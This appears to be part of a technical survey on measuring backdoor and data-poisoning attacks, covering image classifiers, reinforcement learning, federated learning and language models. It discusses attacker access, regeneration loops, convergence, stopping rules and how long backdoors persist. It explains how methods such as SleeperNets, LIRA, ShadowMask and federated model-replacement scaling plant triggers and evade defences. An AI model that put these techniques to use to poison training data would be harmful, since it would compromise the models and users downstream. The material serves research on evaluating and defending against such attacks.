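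The number of rounds is also a poor basis for comparing these methods. Sleeper Agent takes 50 optimisation steps between retrainings at $T=4$, while the attack by Engstrom and colleagues trains a new model for every step. MetaPoison never fully retrains a surrogate on the poisoned data, so its count of regeneration rounds would be zero, yet it uses about 45 times as much surrogate training as Sleeper Agent. All three could be compared by epochs of surrogate training, or by GPU-hours on the same hardware.

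## What access to the victim regeneration assumes

In each regeneration round, the attacker revises the poisoned examples against a model. Souri and colleagues used surrogate models they had trained themselves, which any outsider with enough computing power could do. Other attackers revise their examples against the victim's own model while it trains, and few outsiders could do that. The table lists the possibilities from least access to most.

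| Access | What the attacker must know | What must be repeatable | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot poisoning | The task and the desired behaviour | Nothing | Any dataset that outsiders can add to |
| Regeneration on a surrogate | Roughly what data and architecture the victim will use | Training of the attacker's own model | Anywhere, given computing power |
| Test runs of the victim's training service | How to submit data and test the result, and roughly what clean data the victim will use | The victim's training procedure | Public finetuning services, or a job at the victim company |
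| Revision during training | The victim's current model, or at least its behaviour | Changes to the data between updates | Data streams, user feedback, federated learning, reinforcement learning |
| Full control of training | Everything | Everything | Outsourced training, shared models, dishonest developers |

The order is only approximate, because someone who watches the victim's model train sees more than a customer of a finetuning service, but may get only one run and can't restart it if the poison fails.

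### Rounds that finish before training starts

One-shot poisoning can still involve a lot of optimisation. In *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), the attacker optimises a faint trigger so that triggered images fall near the boundaries between several classes in a network's feature space, then places a few triggered examples in the victim's data. This counts as one-shot because the attacker never retrains a model on the poisoned examples to revise them.

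An attacker who regenerates poisoned data on a surrogate model needs a reasonable guess about the victim. Guessing the wrong architecture can weaken the attack, and Sleeper Agent was less effective on architectures that differed from the surrogate's. But the attacker can run as many rounds of regeneration as time and money allow, and the victim cannot detect them.

Test runs remove some of the attacker's guesswork. Several companies let customers finetune models through an online service. An attacker who expects the victim to use one can buy runs on it, measure the ASR after each and revise the poison set. The oracle queries of Muhamed and colleagues represent this kind of access. The attacker still has to guess the victim's clean data, and a wrong guess about its size can ruin the attack. The provider might also update the base model between the attacker's last test and the victim's run.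 An employee of the victim company could avoid both problems by testing on the real data and the current model.

In all these cases, the attacker finishes the poison set before the victim starts training, so the attack is ordinary data poisoning no matter how many rounds came first.

### Why a fixed dataset rules out live revision

In the formal definition of a backdoor attack in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, every decision the attacker makes comes before the victim's first update.

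Let $\theta_t$ be the victim's parameters after $t$ updates, $F$ the training rule, $D$ the clean data and $P$ the poison set. With a fixed dataset, each update uses a batch $B_t$ drawn from the same examples:

$$\theta_{t+1}=F(\theta_t,B_t),\qquad B_t\subset D\cup P$$

If the attacker instead rebuilds the triggered examples from the victim's current model, the poison set becomes a function of the parameters:

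$$\theta_{t+1}=F(\theta_t,B_t),\qquad B_t\subset D\cup P_t,\qquad P_t=G(\theta_t)$$

Here $G$ is the attacker's method for making poison. To compute $P_t$, the attacker must read $\theta_t$ and replace data that the victim is already using. Someone who posts pictures on the web can do neither. Even someone who buys an expired domain can only change the pictures that the next user downloads.

The usual budgets don't measure this difference. Suppose an attack poisons 500 images and the victim trains for 200 epochs. With a fixed dataset, the model trains on the same 500 poisoned images 200 times. If the attacker rebuilds them every epoch, the model trains on up to 100,000 different ones, each designed for its current state. The poisoning rate, the poison count and the number of exposures are the same in both cases.

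A researcher can easily cross this line by accident, because the same person runs both the attack and the victim's training, often in a single program. A simple check is whether the program could save the complete poison set to disk before the victim's first update. If it couldn't, the researcher can save the final poison set, train a new victim on it from random parameters, and report the new victim's ASR as well. The gap between the two ASRs shows how much of the attack's success depended on live access to the victim.

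### Where the data can change during training

Some systems never have a fixed dataset. A model that learns from a data stream updates as new examples arrive, so an attacker who contributes to the stream can respond to what the model has learned so far. Developers also periodically retrain chatbots on user ratings. These users see the model's answers but not its parameters, and probably get only one chance to adapt per update. In federated learning, the server sends its current model to the participants, so a malicious participant can inspect the parameters before preparing poison for the next round.

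*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) formalizes such settings. At each step, the learner receives one data point and updates its parameters. With probability $\varepsilon$, the point comes from an attacker who has seen the model's entire history and can choose any point in a permitted set. A static attacker, by contrast, has to choose all the poisoned points in advance.

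One of the problems they study, estimating an average, shows why watching the model helps. Suppose a program keeps an estimate of the average of a stream of numbers and moves it a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new number. The attacker may send numbers up to a distance $R$ from the true average. Let $d$ be the estimate's current error, and let $s$ be $+1$ if the attacker pushes up as far as possible and $-1$ if the attacker pushes down. The long-run mean squared error is then

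$$\mathbb{E}[d^2]=\frac{2(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon R\;\mathbb{E}[d\,s]+\eta\,w}{2-\eta}$$

where $w$ is the mean squared distance of the incoming numbers from the true average. Only $\mathbb{E}[d\,s]$ depends on the attacker's strategy. A static attacker can do no better than always push the same way, which makes it $\varepsilon R$. A live attacker pushes in whichever direction the estimate is already wrong, which makes it the average size of the error. That is never smaller than $\varepsilon R$ and can be much larger. If the clean numbers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and $\eta=0.1$, $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $R=2$, the static attacker raises the squared error by about 4% and the live attacker by about 10%.

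Accumulative poisoning applies the same idea to neural networks. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes this attack, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2021. The attacker first feeds the model a series of subtly altered batches that leave its accuracy roughly normal but make it fragile. A final batch then causes a severe drop in accuracy in a single update. (Researchers call this the "trigger batch", but it is unrelated to backdoor triggers.) The attacker designs that batch so that its gradient opposes the gradient of the loss on clean validation data. Gradient matching also compares two gradients but computes them on a surrogate, whereas this attacker uses the victim's actual parameters.

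Adapting poison to the current model can also make it detectable. Zhu, Guo and colleagues compared the current model's outputs with those of an older saved copy. They found that the outputs differ more on poisoned examples tuned to the current model than on clean ones, and that the contrast grows as the saved copy gets older. A victim who keeps old checkpoints therefore has a defence against live attackers, though it may not work against poison made in advance.

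### Fixed and adaptive poisoning at the same rate

The clearest comparison of fixed and adaptive poisoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumes that the attacker has broken into the computer on which the agent trains. The attacker can add a trigger to a small share of the agent's observations and change the corresponding rewards. The attacker wants the agent to take a particular action, such as turning right, whenever it sees the trigger.

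Earlier attackers gave a fixed reward of $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other. Rathbun and colleagues prove that this can fail however large $c$ is. An agent is trained to maximize future rewards as well as immediate ones, and a wrong action may lead to a situation where it can receive $+c$ many times. Raising $c$ increases the penalty and these later rewards by the same factor.

Their attack, SleeperNets, adapts the reward to what the agent expects. In a triggered state, the ideal reward for action $a$ is

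$$r=\mathbb{1}[a=a^{+}]-\gamma V(s')$$

where $a^{+}$ is the target action, $V(s')$ is the total reward the agent can expect from the next state $s'$ under its current behaviour, and $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to the future. The agent judges an action by $r+\gamma V(s')$. The two future terms cancel, so only the choice of action matters. Because $V$ changes as the agent learns, the attacker has to keep recalculating the reward. SleeperNets waits until the agent finishes an episode (one complete attempt at the task), estimates $V$ from the rewards that followed, and alters the record before the agent learns from it. It also corrects the reward of the preceding step, so that the agent's normal behaviour doesn't change.

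Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with two older attacks that use fixed rewards. TrojDRL-W poisons regularly throughout training, while BadRL-M poisons only states in which the target action would do the most damage. All three attacks had the same poisoning budget in each environment, and each result is the average of three training runs.

| Environment | Budget (share of observations) | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
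|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| Car Racing (video game) | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
| Safety Car (robotics) | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Q*bert (video game) | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% |
| Breakout (video game) | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Trade BTC (trading) | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% |

The advantage over TrojDRL-W ranges from almost nothing on Breakout to 43 points on Highway Merge. On Highway Merge, SleeperNets reached 95% with a budget of 0.25%, while TrojDRL-W needed 2.5% to reach 92%. With a budget of 0.1%, both failed. (The appendix table with these figures appears to swap the labels of the two older attacks. The main text and another table support the reading given here.)

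The researchers also tuned SleeperNets more. The table shows each attack's best setting, and they tried two settings for each older attack but six for SleeperNets, with three strengths of the future-reward correction. On Car Racing, the correction setting determined the ranking. SleeperNets reached only 22% to 23% without the correction, well below TrojDRL-W, but 100% with the full correction and the larger reward. On Highway Merge, it reached 100% without the correction at the same $c$ as TrojDRL-W, which Rathbun and colleagues attribute to the attacker's view of the complete episode.

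All three attackers had broken into the same machine, so the comparison isolates how they used their access but doesn't show how much they would have lost without it. The loss could be large, because all three used live measurements of the ASR to decide when to poison. They stopped whenever it stood at 100%, which cut SleeperNets' actual poisoning rate on Breakout to 0.001%. That figure is therefore little evidence of what the same rate would achieve in a dataset prepared in advance. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolated training systems, which would deny attackers this access.

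### Full control of training

Several well-known image backdoors go further and train the trigger and the victim model together. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) introduced a network that generates triggers and trained it jointly with the target classifier. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, gave every image its own trigger, designed not to work on any other image. Their attack reached 99.32% ASR and 94.65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They state that the attacker has total control over training and hands the finished network to a customer. They ignore defences that inspect the training data because the customer never sees that data.

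*LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) also learns a different faint pattern for each image. It alternates between improving the pattern generator and training the classifier, then freezes the generator and trains only the classifier. BackdoorBench's *attack.LIRA* follows the same two stages. Doan and colleagues report ASRs of 100% on four datasets. They point out that earlier attackers chose the trigger function before training and kept it fixed, as data poisoning requires.

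Poisoning rates mean little for these attacks. Nguyen and Tran give 10% of the training images a working trigger and the attacker's label. Another 10% get a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label, so the attacker alters 20% of the images. LIRA trains the classifier on a clean and a triggered version of every image, weighted equally, as if half the data were poisoned. A table that places LIRA's 100% next to BadNets' 74.2% at a 1% poisoning rate would compare a dishonest supplier who trains the model with an attacker who only altered 500 images.

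An attacker who alternates between updating the trigger and retraining a model doesn't always need control of the victim. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), which attacks malware detectors, adapts input-model co-optimisation. It repeatedly updates the trigger against an approximation of the backdoored model, then retrains that approximation on newly triggered examples. This is regeneration on a surrogate if the attacker owns the approximate model and later uses the finished trigger to poison a separate victim. But if the retrained model is the one the victim will use, the attacker controls training.

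*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from controlling training when poisoning rates are equal. Masked diffusion models learn to restore tokens that a mask symbol has replaced, and they write text by starting from a sequence of masked tokens and filling them in over many steps. The paper's attack, ShadowMask, changes training on poisoned examples by putting the trigger word where the mask symbol would normally go. The data-only baseline inserts the trigger once into the input, puts the target text at the start of the output and does not change the training procedure. The table shows results averaged over two datasets and two backdoors.

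| Poisoning rate | ShadowMask, pretraining | Data only, pretraining | ShadowMask, finetuning | Data only, finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 2% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 77% | 93% | 15% |
| 1% | 97% | 81% | 95% | 42% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 93% | 95% | 66% |

In pretraining, controlling the training process adds 92 points at a 0.1% poisoning rate but only 7 at 2.5%. Cao and colleagues call the data-only baseline ineffective, which is fair at 0.1% but not at 2.5%, where the baseline reached 86% to 98% in pretraining. Individual results are also noisy. In one setting, the baseline fell from 93% to 72% when the poisoning rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%.

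The two methods poison the same number of examples, but ShadowMask inserts more copies of the trigger, because it puts one in every hidden position while the baseline puts only one in each poisoned example. The baseline is also simple and doesn't search for effective examples. The gap therefore overstates the advantage that controlling training gives over the best data-only attack. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more than pure data poisoning does, but argue that the assumption is realistic when people download models from strangers or outsource their training.

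Such an attacker does not have to keep the poisoning rate low, and neither does the malicious developer in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, who publishes a biased model on a site such as Hugging Face, where users know little about how a model was made. The attack works only if people adopt the model, so the model has to score well on standard tests. The backdoor should also survive attempts to remove it, or removing it should damage the model. A fair comparison of such attacks would fix the minimum test score and the defences instead of the poisoning rate.

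### Realistic tests and upper bounds

A regenerated attack is a realistic test when a plausible attacker could carry out every round with the models, data and time they have. Sleeper Agent is realistic for an outsider who can guess the victim's architecture and obtain similar data. A search that queries the victim's own training procedure is realistic for an employee, or for a customer of the same finetuning service who can guess the clean data. SleeperNets is realistic for an intruder on the training machine, and LIRA for a dishonest supplier.

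The same experiments represent an upper-bound attacker when the threat is someone with less access. Assuming this stronger attacker is sensible if the defender can't rule out a leak or an insider, or wants a defence that doesn't depend on secrecy. Bose and colleagues give their attacker complete knowledge for this reason. They concede that this may seem unrealistic, but note that attackers can sometimes infer a model's hidden parameters from its predictions alone.

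However, giving the attacker more access doesn't make the measured ASR an upper bound. Let $A^{*}_{L}$ be the highest ASR that any attacker could achieve with access $L$, and $\hat A_{L}$ the ASR that a particular search found. If access $M$ includes everything in $L$, then

$$A^{*}_{L}\le A^{*}_{M}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat A_{M}\le A^{*}_{M}$$

Neither inequality determines whether $\hat A_{M}$ is above or below $A^{*}_{L}$. A poor search with live access can do worse than a good one with only a surrogate, so a defence that stops the first may still fail against the second. This can easily happen with heuristic searches, because they follow approximate gradients, start from a few random points and stop when the computing budget runs out. Extra computation doesn't guarantee a better result. MetaPoison, for example, used more of it than one-shot gradient matching and did worse.

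A true upper bound requires a proof that covers every possible strategy. Bose and colleagues provide one for their live attacker. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the loss the attacker wants to raise and $\theta'$ the parameters after the next update. For any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the attacker's long-run average loss is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\ \Big\{\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\mid\theta,z\big]-\lambda(\theta)\Big\}$$

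where $z$ is the attacker's data point and the expectation includes the chance that the learner receives a clean point instead. The proof relies on the fact that, once the system has settled down, the average value of $\lambda$ no longer changes from one step to the next. Adding the change in $\lambda$ to the loss therefore leaves the long-run average the same, and no average can exceed the largest value of the quantity being averaged. A well-chosen $\lambda$ makes the bound tighter.

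Bose and colleagues calculated such bounds for linear classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They also ran three heuristic attacks, two based on gradients and one that flips labels. The strongest attack always stayed below the bound, so the true worst case lies between that attack's result and the bound. These attacks were meant to raise the model's general error, not plant a backdoor. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. The backdoor results for deep networks discussed here have no such bound, so even the highest ASR among them is only a lower estimate of what an attacker with the same access could achieve.

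## What it means to train to convergence

"Training to convergence" may mean that the attacker repeats regeneration rounds until the poisoned examples stop improving, or that the victim trains until its model stops improving. A backdoor can also be stable in that it remains after the victim trains the finished model further on clean data. One kind of stability doesn't imply another. The regeneration rounds can continue forever without converging even though every model in them trains to completion, and a backdoor whose attack success rate has levelled off at 95% can disappear after a short finetune on clean data.

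### Whether the regeneration loop settles

Let $P_t$ be the poison set in round $t$, $D$ the clean data, and $\theta_t$ the parameters of a surrogate trained on both. Let $q(P,\theta_t)$ be the attacker's estimate, made with that surrogate, of how well a poison set $P$ would work. Each round has two steps:

$$\theta_t=\text{Train}(D\cup P_t),\qquad P_{t+1}=\arg\max_{P}\ q(P,\theta_t)$$

The loop has settled when a revision leaves the poison unchanged, so that $P_{t+1}=P_t$. Suppose the attacker can choose only between two poison sets, A and B, with these invented values:

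| Poison set | Estimate from a surrogate trained on A | Estimate from a surrogate trained on B | ASR on new victims trained on this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 45% |

An attacker who starts with A trains a surrogate on it, finds that B has the higher estimate, and switches to B. A surrogate trained on B then gives A the higher estimate, so the attacker switches back, and the loop alternates for as long as it runs. Something similar could happen with real attacks, because a surrogate that has fitted one set of poisoned examples has little left to learn from them, so examples it hasn't trained on look more useful.

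In this example, the attacker ends with set A and an ASR of 60% after an even number of revisions, but with set B and an ASR of 45% after an odd number, so one more round can weaken the attack. The attacker makes every switch based on an estimated ASR of 80%, which neither set achieves on a new victim.

There is a theory of when such loops settle. Performative prediction, a branch of learning theory, studies models whose use changes the data that later models train on. Regeneration fits this description, since the attacker's response to each surrogate changes the next training set. *Performative Prediction* (2020) identifies conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model $\theta^*$, meaning one that is already the best fit to the data it gives rise to. The loss must curve upwards by at least some amount $\gamma$ in every direction, which gives it a single lowest point.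 Its gradients must also change smoothly, with a limit $\beta$. Finally, a small change in the model may cause only a small shift in the data, with a limit $\varepsilon$ on the ratio between them. Each round then brings the model closer to the stable one:

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert$$

If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, the inequality does not guarantee that the distance shrinks. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee fails if any of the conditions fails, and according to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), ordinary convexity is not enough.

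Deep networks don't have convex losses, but convexity may not be necessary, because *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces that condition with a different limit on how strongly the data respond to the model. However, an attacker has no reason to keep the response small. A small poisoning budget limits how much of the data can change, but a tiny change in the surrogate can still make the attacker replace all nine examples in a poison set at once, as in the switch from A to B.

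Some alternating procedures do settle, because both steps lower the same objective. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) alternates between training a model on part of a dataset and reselecting the examples on which that model has the lowest loss. Its objective can't fall below zero, so changes in the objective must eventually become negligible, at least if each training step finds the exact best fit. In a regeneration loop, however, training lowers the surrogate's loss on the data while revision lowers the attacker's loss, so either step can undo the other's progress.

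Averaging over rounds is one way to stabilise the loop. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, without any assumption about how the data respond, that retraining reaches stability if the learner chooses at random among the models from all the rounds. Ordinary victims don't deploy a random mixture of models, but an attacker could do something similar by keeping old surrogates and optimising the poison against several of them. This should dampen cycles, but it would not guarantee a high ASR, because a stable poison set can still be weak.

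### When to stop the loop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, which at least makes the amount of computation clear. Another is to stop when some quantity changes by less than a threshold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes stopping when the updates to the model's weights become small, but that rule doesn't suit an attacker who restarts every surrogate from a new random initialization, because two such surrogates will have very different weights even if they trained on identical data.

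Stopping when the attacker's estimate levels off is risky too, because the estimate can keep rising after the attack has stopped improving. Muhamed and colleagues trained a language model to write poisoned examples, using a learned predictor of their effect as the reward. In the refusal setting, the predicted reward rose steadily over 200 steps while the real ASR fluctuated around 60%. Updating the predictor with new measurements reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On the small SmolLM-360M model, the ASR levelled off at 28% with a fixed predictor and reached 56% when they updated the predictor every five steps.

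Measuring the ASR on newly trained victims is safer than measuring it on the last surrogate in the loop. That surrogate trained on the previous version of the poison, and the attacker has just tuned the current version to its parameters. A new victim starts from different random parameters and trains on the current version from beginning to end. If the attacker saves the poison set with the highest ASR on new victims so far, the best recorded ASR can't fall even when the loop cycles, but the final set still needs a separate test.

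One victim per round is rarely enough. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the standard deviation of the ASR between runs was typically 14 to 22 points near the poison count at which the attack began to work, although each run also drew different poisoned examples. If a fixed poison set's ASR has a standard deviation of 15 points between victims, the attacker needs 72 victims per round for a five-point gain to equal two standard errors. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the attacker needs eight. With only a few victims per round, a rule such as "stop when the ASR improves by less than two points" will often trigger by chance. This is also why the apparent plateau in Sleeper Agent after four retrainings is so uncertain.

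### Whether the victim's training has settled

For a single training run, let $m(t)$ be a measure of progress after epoch $t$. A typical convergence rule stops at the first epoch where

$$|m(t)-m(t-w)|\le\delta$$

for some window of $w$ epochs and some tolerance $\delta$. Training loss, clean validation accuracy and ASR can satisfy this rule at very different times. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which plants backdoors in pretrained image models, the ASR passed 90% while clean accuracy was still near 20%. The backdoor had almost finished developing in a model that nobody would deploy.

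Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that this head start was common in image classifiers. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, one at a time, and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The poisoned loss fell faster for all nine, and was almost zero after two epochs for all but SIG, feature collision and a latent backdoor attack. The model also tended to learn the attacks with the highest ASRs fastest.

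BadNets was among the attacks learned quickly, unlike in BackdoorBench. Li, Koren and colleagues trained without data augmentation, so their result fits Wu and colleagues' suspicion that augmentation had slowed BadNets down. Learning speed therefore depends on the victim's training recipe as well as on the attack. It also depends on the poisoning budget, since the poisoned loss fell faster at higher poisoning rates, and 10% is a high rate.

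Backdoors with several target labels can also be slower to learn. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used one trigger that sends images to different wrong labels depending on their original class, so the model must recognise both the trigger and the object. At a 0.2% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 87.8% with one target label and 43.8% with ten. They argue that such a backdoor is not necessarily easier to learn than the ordinary task, which would explain why the defence from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* failed against it. Final ASRs don't measure learning speed directly, but the explanation is plausible.

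### Rankings that depend on training length

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) provides the clearest example of a slow backdoor. The goal was to make a classifier assign any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels on demand. The baseline gave each label its own random patch. The proposed attack gave similar classes similar patches, so that learning one patch would help the model learn others.

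The victim learned the proposed backdoor gradually throughout training. It learned the baseline backdoor only after about 70 epochs, when it began to overfit, memorising its training data instead of improving on new images. All the victims used early stopping, the common practice of ending training once validation accuracy stops improving or overfitting begins.

| Poisoned images | Proposed attack | Baseline |
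|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 95.7% | 100% |

With 5,000 poisoned images, the proposed attack led the baseline by 93 points. Schneider and colleagues attribute much of the baseline's weakness to early stopping, so a victim that trained for longer might have learned both backdoors. With 8,000 poisoned images, the victim learned the baseline's backdoor before training stopped, and the baseline's success rate jumped from 2% to 100%, surpassing the proposed attack. Comparing attacks at only one combination of poison count and training length can therefore be misleading.

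Similar reversals occur in attacks that aim to ruin a model's general accuracy, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers for 100 epochs on fully poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. They recorded the final test accuracy and the highest test accuracy at any epoch. A victim with clean validation data would get roughly the highest accuracy by keeping the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

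| Poison | Final accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise, 250 optimisation steps | 8.2% | 57.3% |
| Adversarial noise, 100 optimisation steps | 11.6% | 45.0% |
| Four coloured blocks, the same for each class | 11.5% | 24.5% |

The 250-step attack is the strongest of the three by final accuracy but the weakest by the highest accuracy reached during training. A victim of this attack who stopped training at epoch 8 would have a model seven times as accurate as one who trained to the end. Across all the poisons tested, those that brought the training loss below 0.5 sooner also kept the highest accuracy lower.

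This result doesn't apply directly to backdoors. Damage to general accuracy is visible on clean validation data, so a victim who picks the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy avoids the worst ones. A backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, so the same victim avoids it only if the model learns the backdoor later than the ordinary task.

### A few epochs of finetuning

These image experiments ran for up to 100 epochs. Language-model finetuning is usually much shorter, so a backdoor that needs a long time to develop may never appear. For example, *The 'Sure' Trap* finetuned its Llama models for a single epoch.

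Recent tests suggest that some backdoors need only slightly longer training. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the trigger is an emotional writing style and 1% of the finetuning data is poisoned. In one run on Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate was 93.2% after two epochs and about 97% after four and six. The test started at epoch 2, so it can't show whether one epoch would have been enough. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisons the written reasoning in training examples, attack success rose sharply and levelled off around the third or fourth epoch. Benchmark scores followed a similar course, so a victim who stopped early to avoid the attack would also have lost some of the model's reasoning ability.

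A checkpoint from a long run isn't quite the same as a finished short run. If the learning rate falls over six epochs, it is still fairly high at the end of the second, whereas a two-epoch run would have reduced it almost to zero by then. An evaluator who wants to know what happens to victims who train for two epochs should therefore include complete two-epoch runs.

Epoch counts can be misleading because the number of updates in an epoch depends on the batch size. Muhamed and colleagues finetuned for 50 or 100 epochs in their main experiments, which sounds extremely long for a language model, but they used full-batch updates, so 50 epochs meant only 50 updates. By comparison, one epoch on 10,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 313 updates.

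Adding clean data while holding the number of epochs fixed also lengthens training. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had to separate the effect of the added data from the effect of longer training. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German, for prompts containing the name Michael. They then finetuned another copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists for ten epochs, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for prompts without that name, the model answered in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael.

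The larger dataset took 21 times as many updates, which could have explained the result. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained a model on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, and it still never answered in German. The clean examples seem to have mattered, probably because they taught the model that number lists without the name are unrelated to German. This is an exception to the usual expectation that clean data either weaken a backdoor or have no effect on it.

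The same effect appeared in a small digit classifier when every run took an equal number of steps. The poisoned examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised the backdoor's success on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%, even though the model must have trained on each poisoned image fewer times.

### Four ways to stop the victim

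The stopping rule determines what is held equal across victim models. An evaluator can train every model for the same number of steps or epochs, or train each one until its clean validation score or its attack success rate (ASR) levels off.

| Stopping rule | What it equalises | Attacks it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | The number of updates | Attacks tested on smaller datasets, where poisoned examples recur more often |
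| Equal epochs | The number of passes over each example | Fast-learned attacks if the number is small; it gives slow ones a chance if the number is large |
| Plateau in clean validation | Progress on the ordinary task | Attacks that the model learns before or alongside that task |
| Plateau in ASR | Progress on the backdoor | Slow-learned attacks, if their ASR begins to rise before the rule stops the run |

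Equal steps and equal epochs are the same rule when the dataset and batch size are the same, but they differ when a comparison covers datasets of different sizes. For example, with 100 poisoned examples, a batch size of 32 and 3,125 steps, the victim trains on each poisoned example ten times if the dataset has 10,000 examples, but only once if it has 100,000.

Stopping when clean validation performance plateaus is usually the most realistic rule for a data-poisoning attack, because the victim can measure clean performance and has a reason to stop there. This rule would penalise the baseline from *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, but the penalty reflects a real weakness against victims who stop early. For victims who train for a fixed number of epochs, as many do when finetuning, the appropriate test compares attacks after equal numbers of epochs, at the training lengths those victims use.

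Training until ASR plateaus can end too early for a slow attack, although the rule can seem fairer because it gives every backdoor time to develop. If an attack's ASR stays near zero for 70 epochs, its curve is already flat after ten. The evaluator therefore has to set a minimum training length, and that choice may decide whether the slow attack's score is high or near zero.

Some researchers go further and report the highest ASR at any checkpoint. With $A(t)$ as the ASR at epoch $t$ and $t_{\text{stop}}$ as the epoch at which the victim would stop,

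$$\max_t A(t)\ge A(t_{\text{stop}})$$

and the gap can be very large. When Clarke and colleagues repeated the German experiment on another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, and updated all of its parameters, the model learned the backdoor, but in most runs the rate of German answers fell to 0% in later epochs. By its highest ASR, the attack would look successful in runs where the finished model had no measurable backdoor.

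To obtain that highest ASR, someone would have to test every checkpoint with the trigger and then make the victim deploy the one that works best for the attacker. A dishonest supplier who trains the model can do both, so the highest ASR is a fair measure for that attacker. For any other attacker, such as an outsider who posted poisoned text on the web and can do neither, it is an upper bound, and it overstates their success most when a backdoor appears briefly and then fades. Taking the maximum also inflates noisy results, as it does in tuning.

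### Whether the backdoor lasts

If training continues after the poisoning stops, the timing of the poisoning matters. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a model that predicts the next word a user will type. The experiment treated each of about 83,000 Reddit users as a phone, and 100 of these phones contributed updates in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

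Backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000, as the model approached convergence, tended to last for a long time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that early updates from honest participants are large and share common patterns, so they overwrite the backdoor. Later updates mostly reflect features specific to each participant and cancel out when the server averages them.

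This attacker did more than poison data. A single participant trained a backdoored model $X$ and submitted

$$\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G)+G$$

where $G$ is the current shared model, $n$ the number of participants and $\eta$ the server's learning rate. The factor $n/\eta$, which was 100 here, cancels the effect of averaging, so $X$ replaces the shared model almost entirely. Poisoned data alone failed to plant a backdoor in a single round. The timing experiment also used just one trigger sentence, and the researchers found that backdoors with common trigger sentences faded faster than those with unusual ones.

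Late poison may not have the same advantage in ordinary training. Take again a linear classifier with one weight for the trigger, and let $\lambda$ be the rate at which later clean training erases it. A poisoned batch at step $t$ adds an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta_t$, and what remains at the end is proportional to

$$\eta_t\,\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{s>t}\eta_s\Big)$$

If the learning rate is constant, the last batches have the most effect on the final model. If it falls steadily from $\eta_0$ to zero over $T$ steps, very late batches change the model very little, while the effects of very early ones have the longest time to fade. A batch then has the most effect when a fraction $1/\sqrt{\lambda\eta_0T}$ of training remains, provided that $\lambda\eta_0T$ is greater than 1. If $\lambda\eta_0T=4$, this is halfway through training. The federated attacker avoided this trade-off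 by scaling up the update.

How easily a model learns a backdoor is separate from how long it keeps it. Souly and colleagues found that Pythia checkpoints from early and late in pretraining learned a backdoor about equally easily, even at their original learning rates. This doesn't show that backdoors learned early and late would last equally long.

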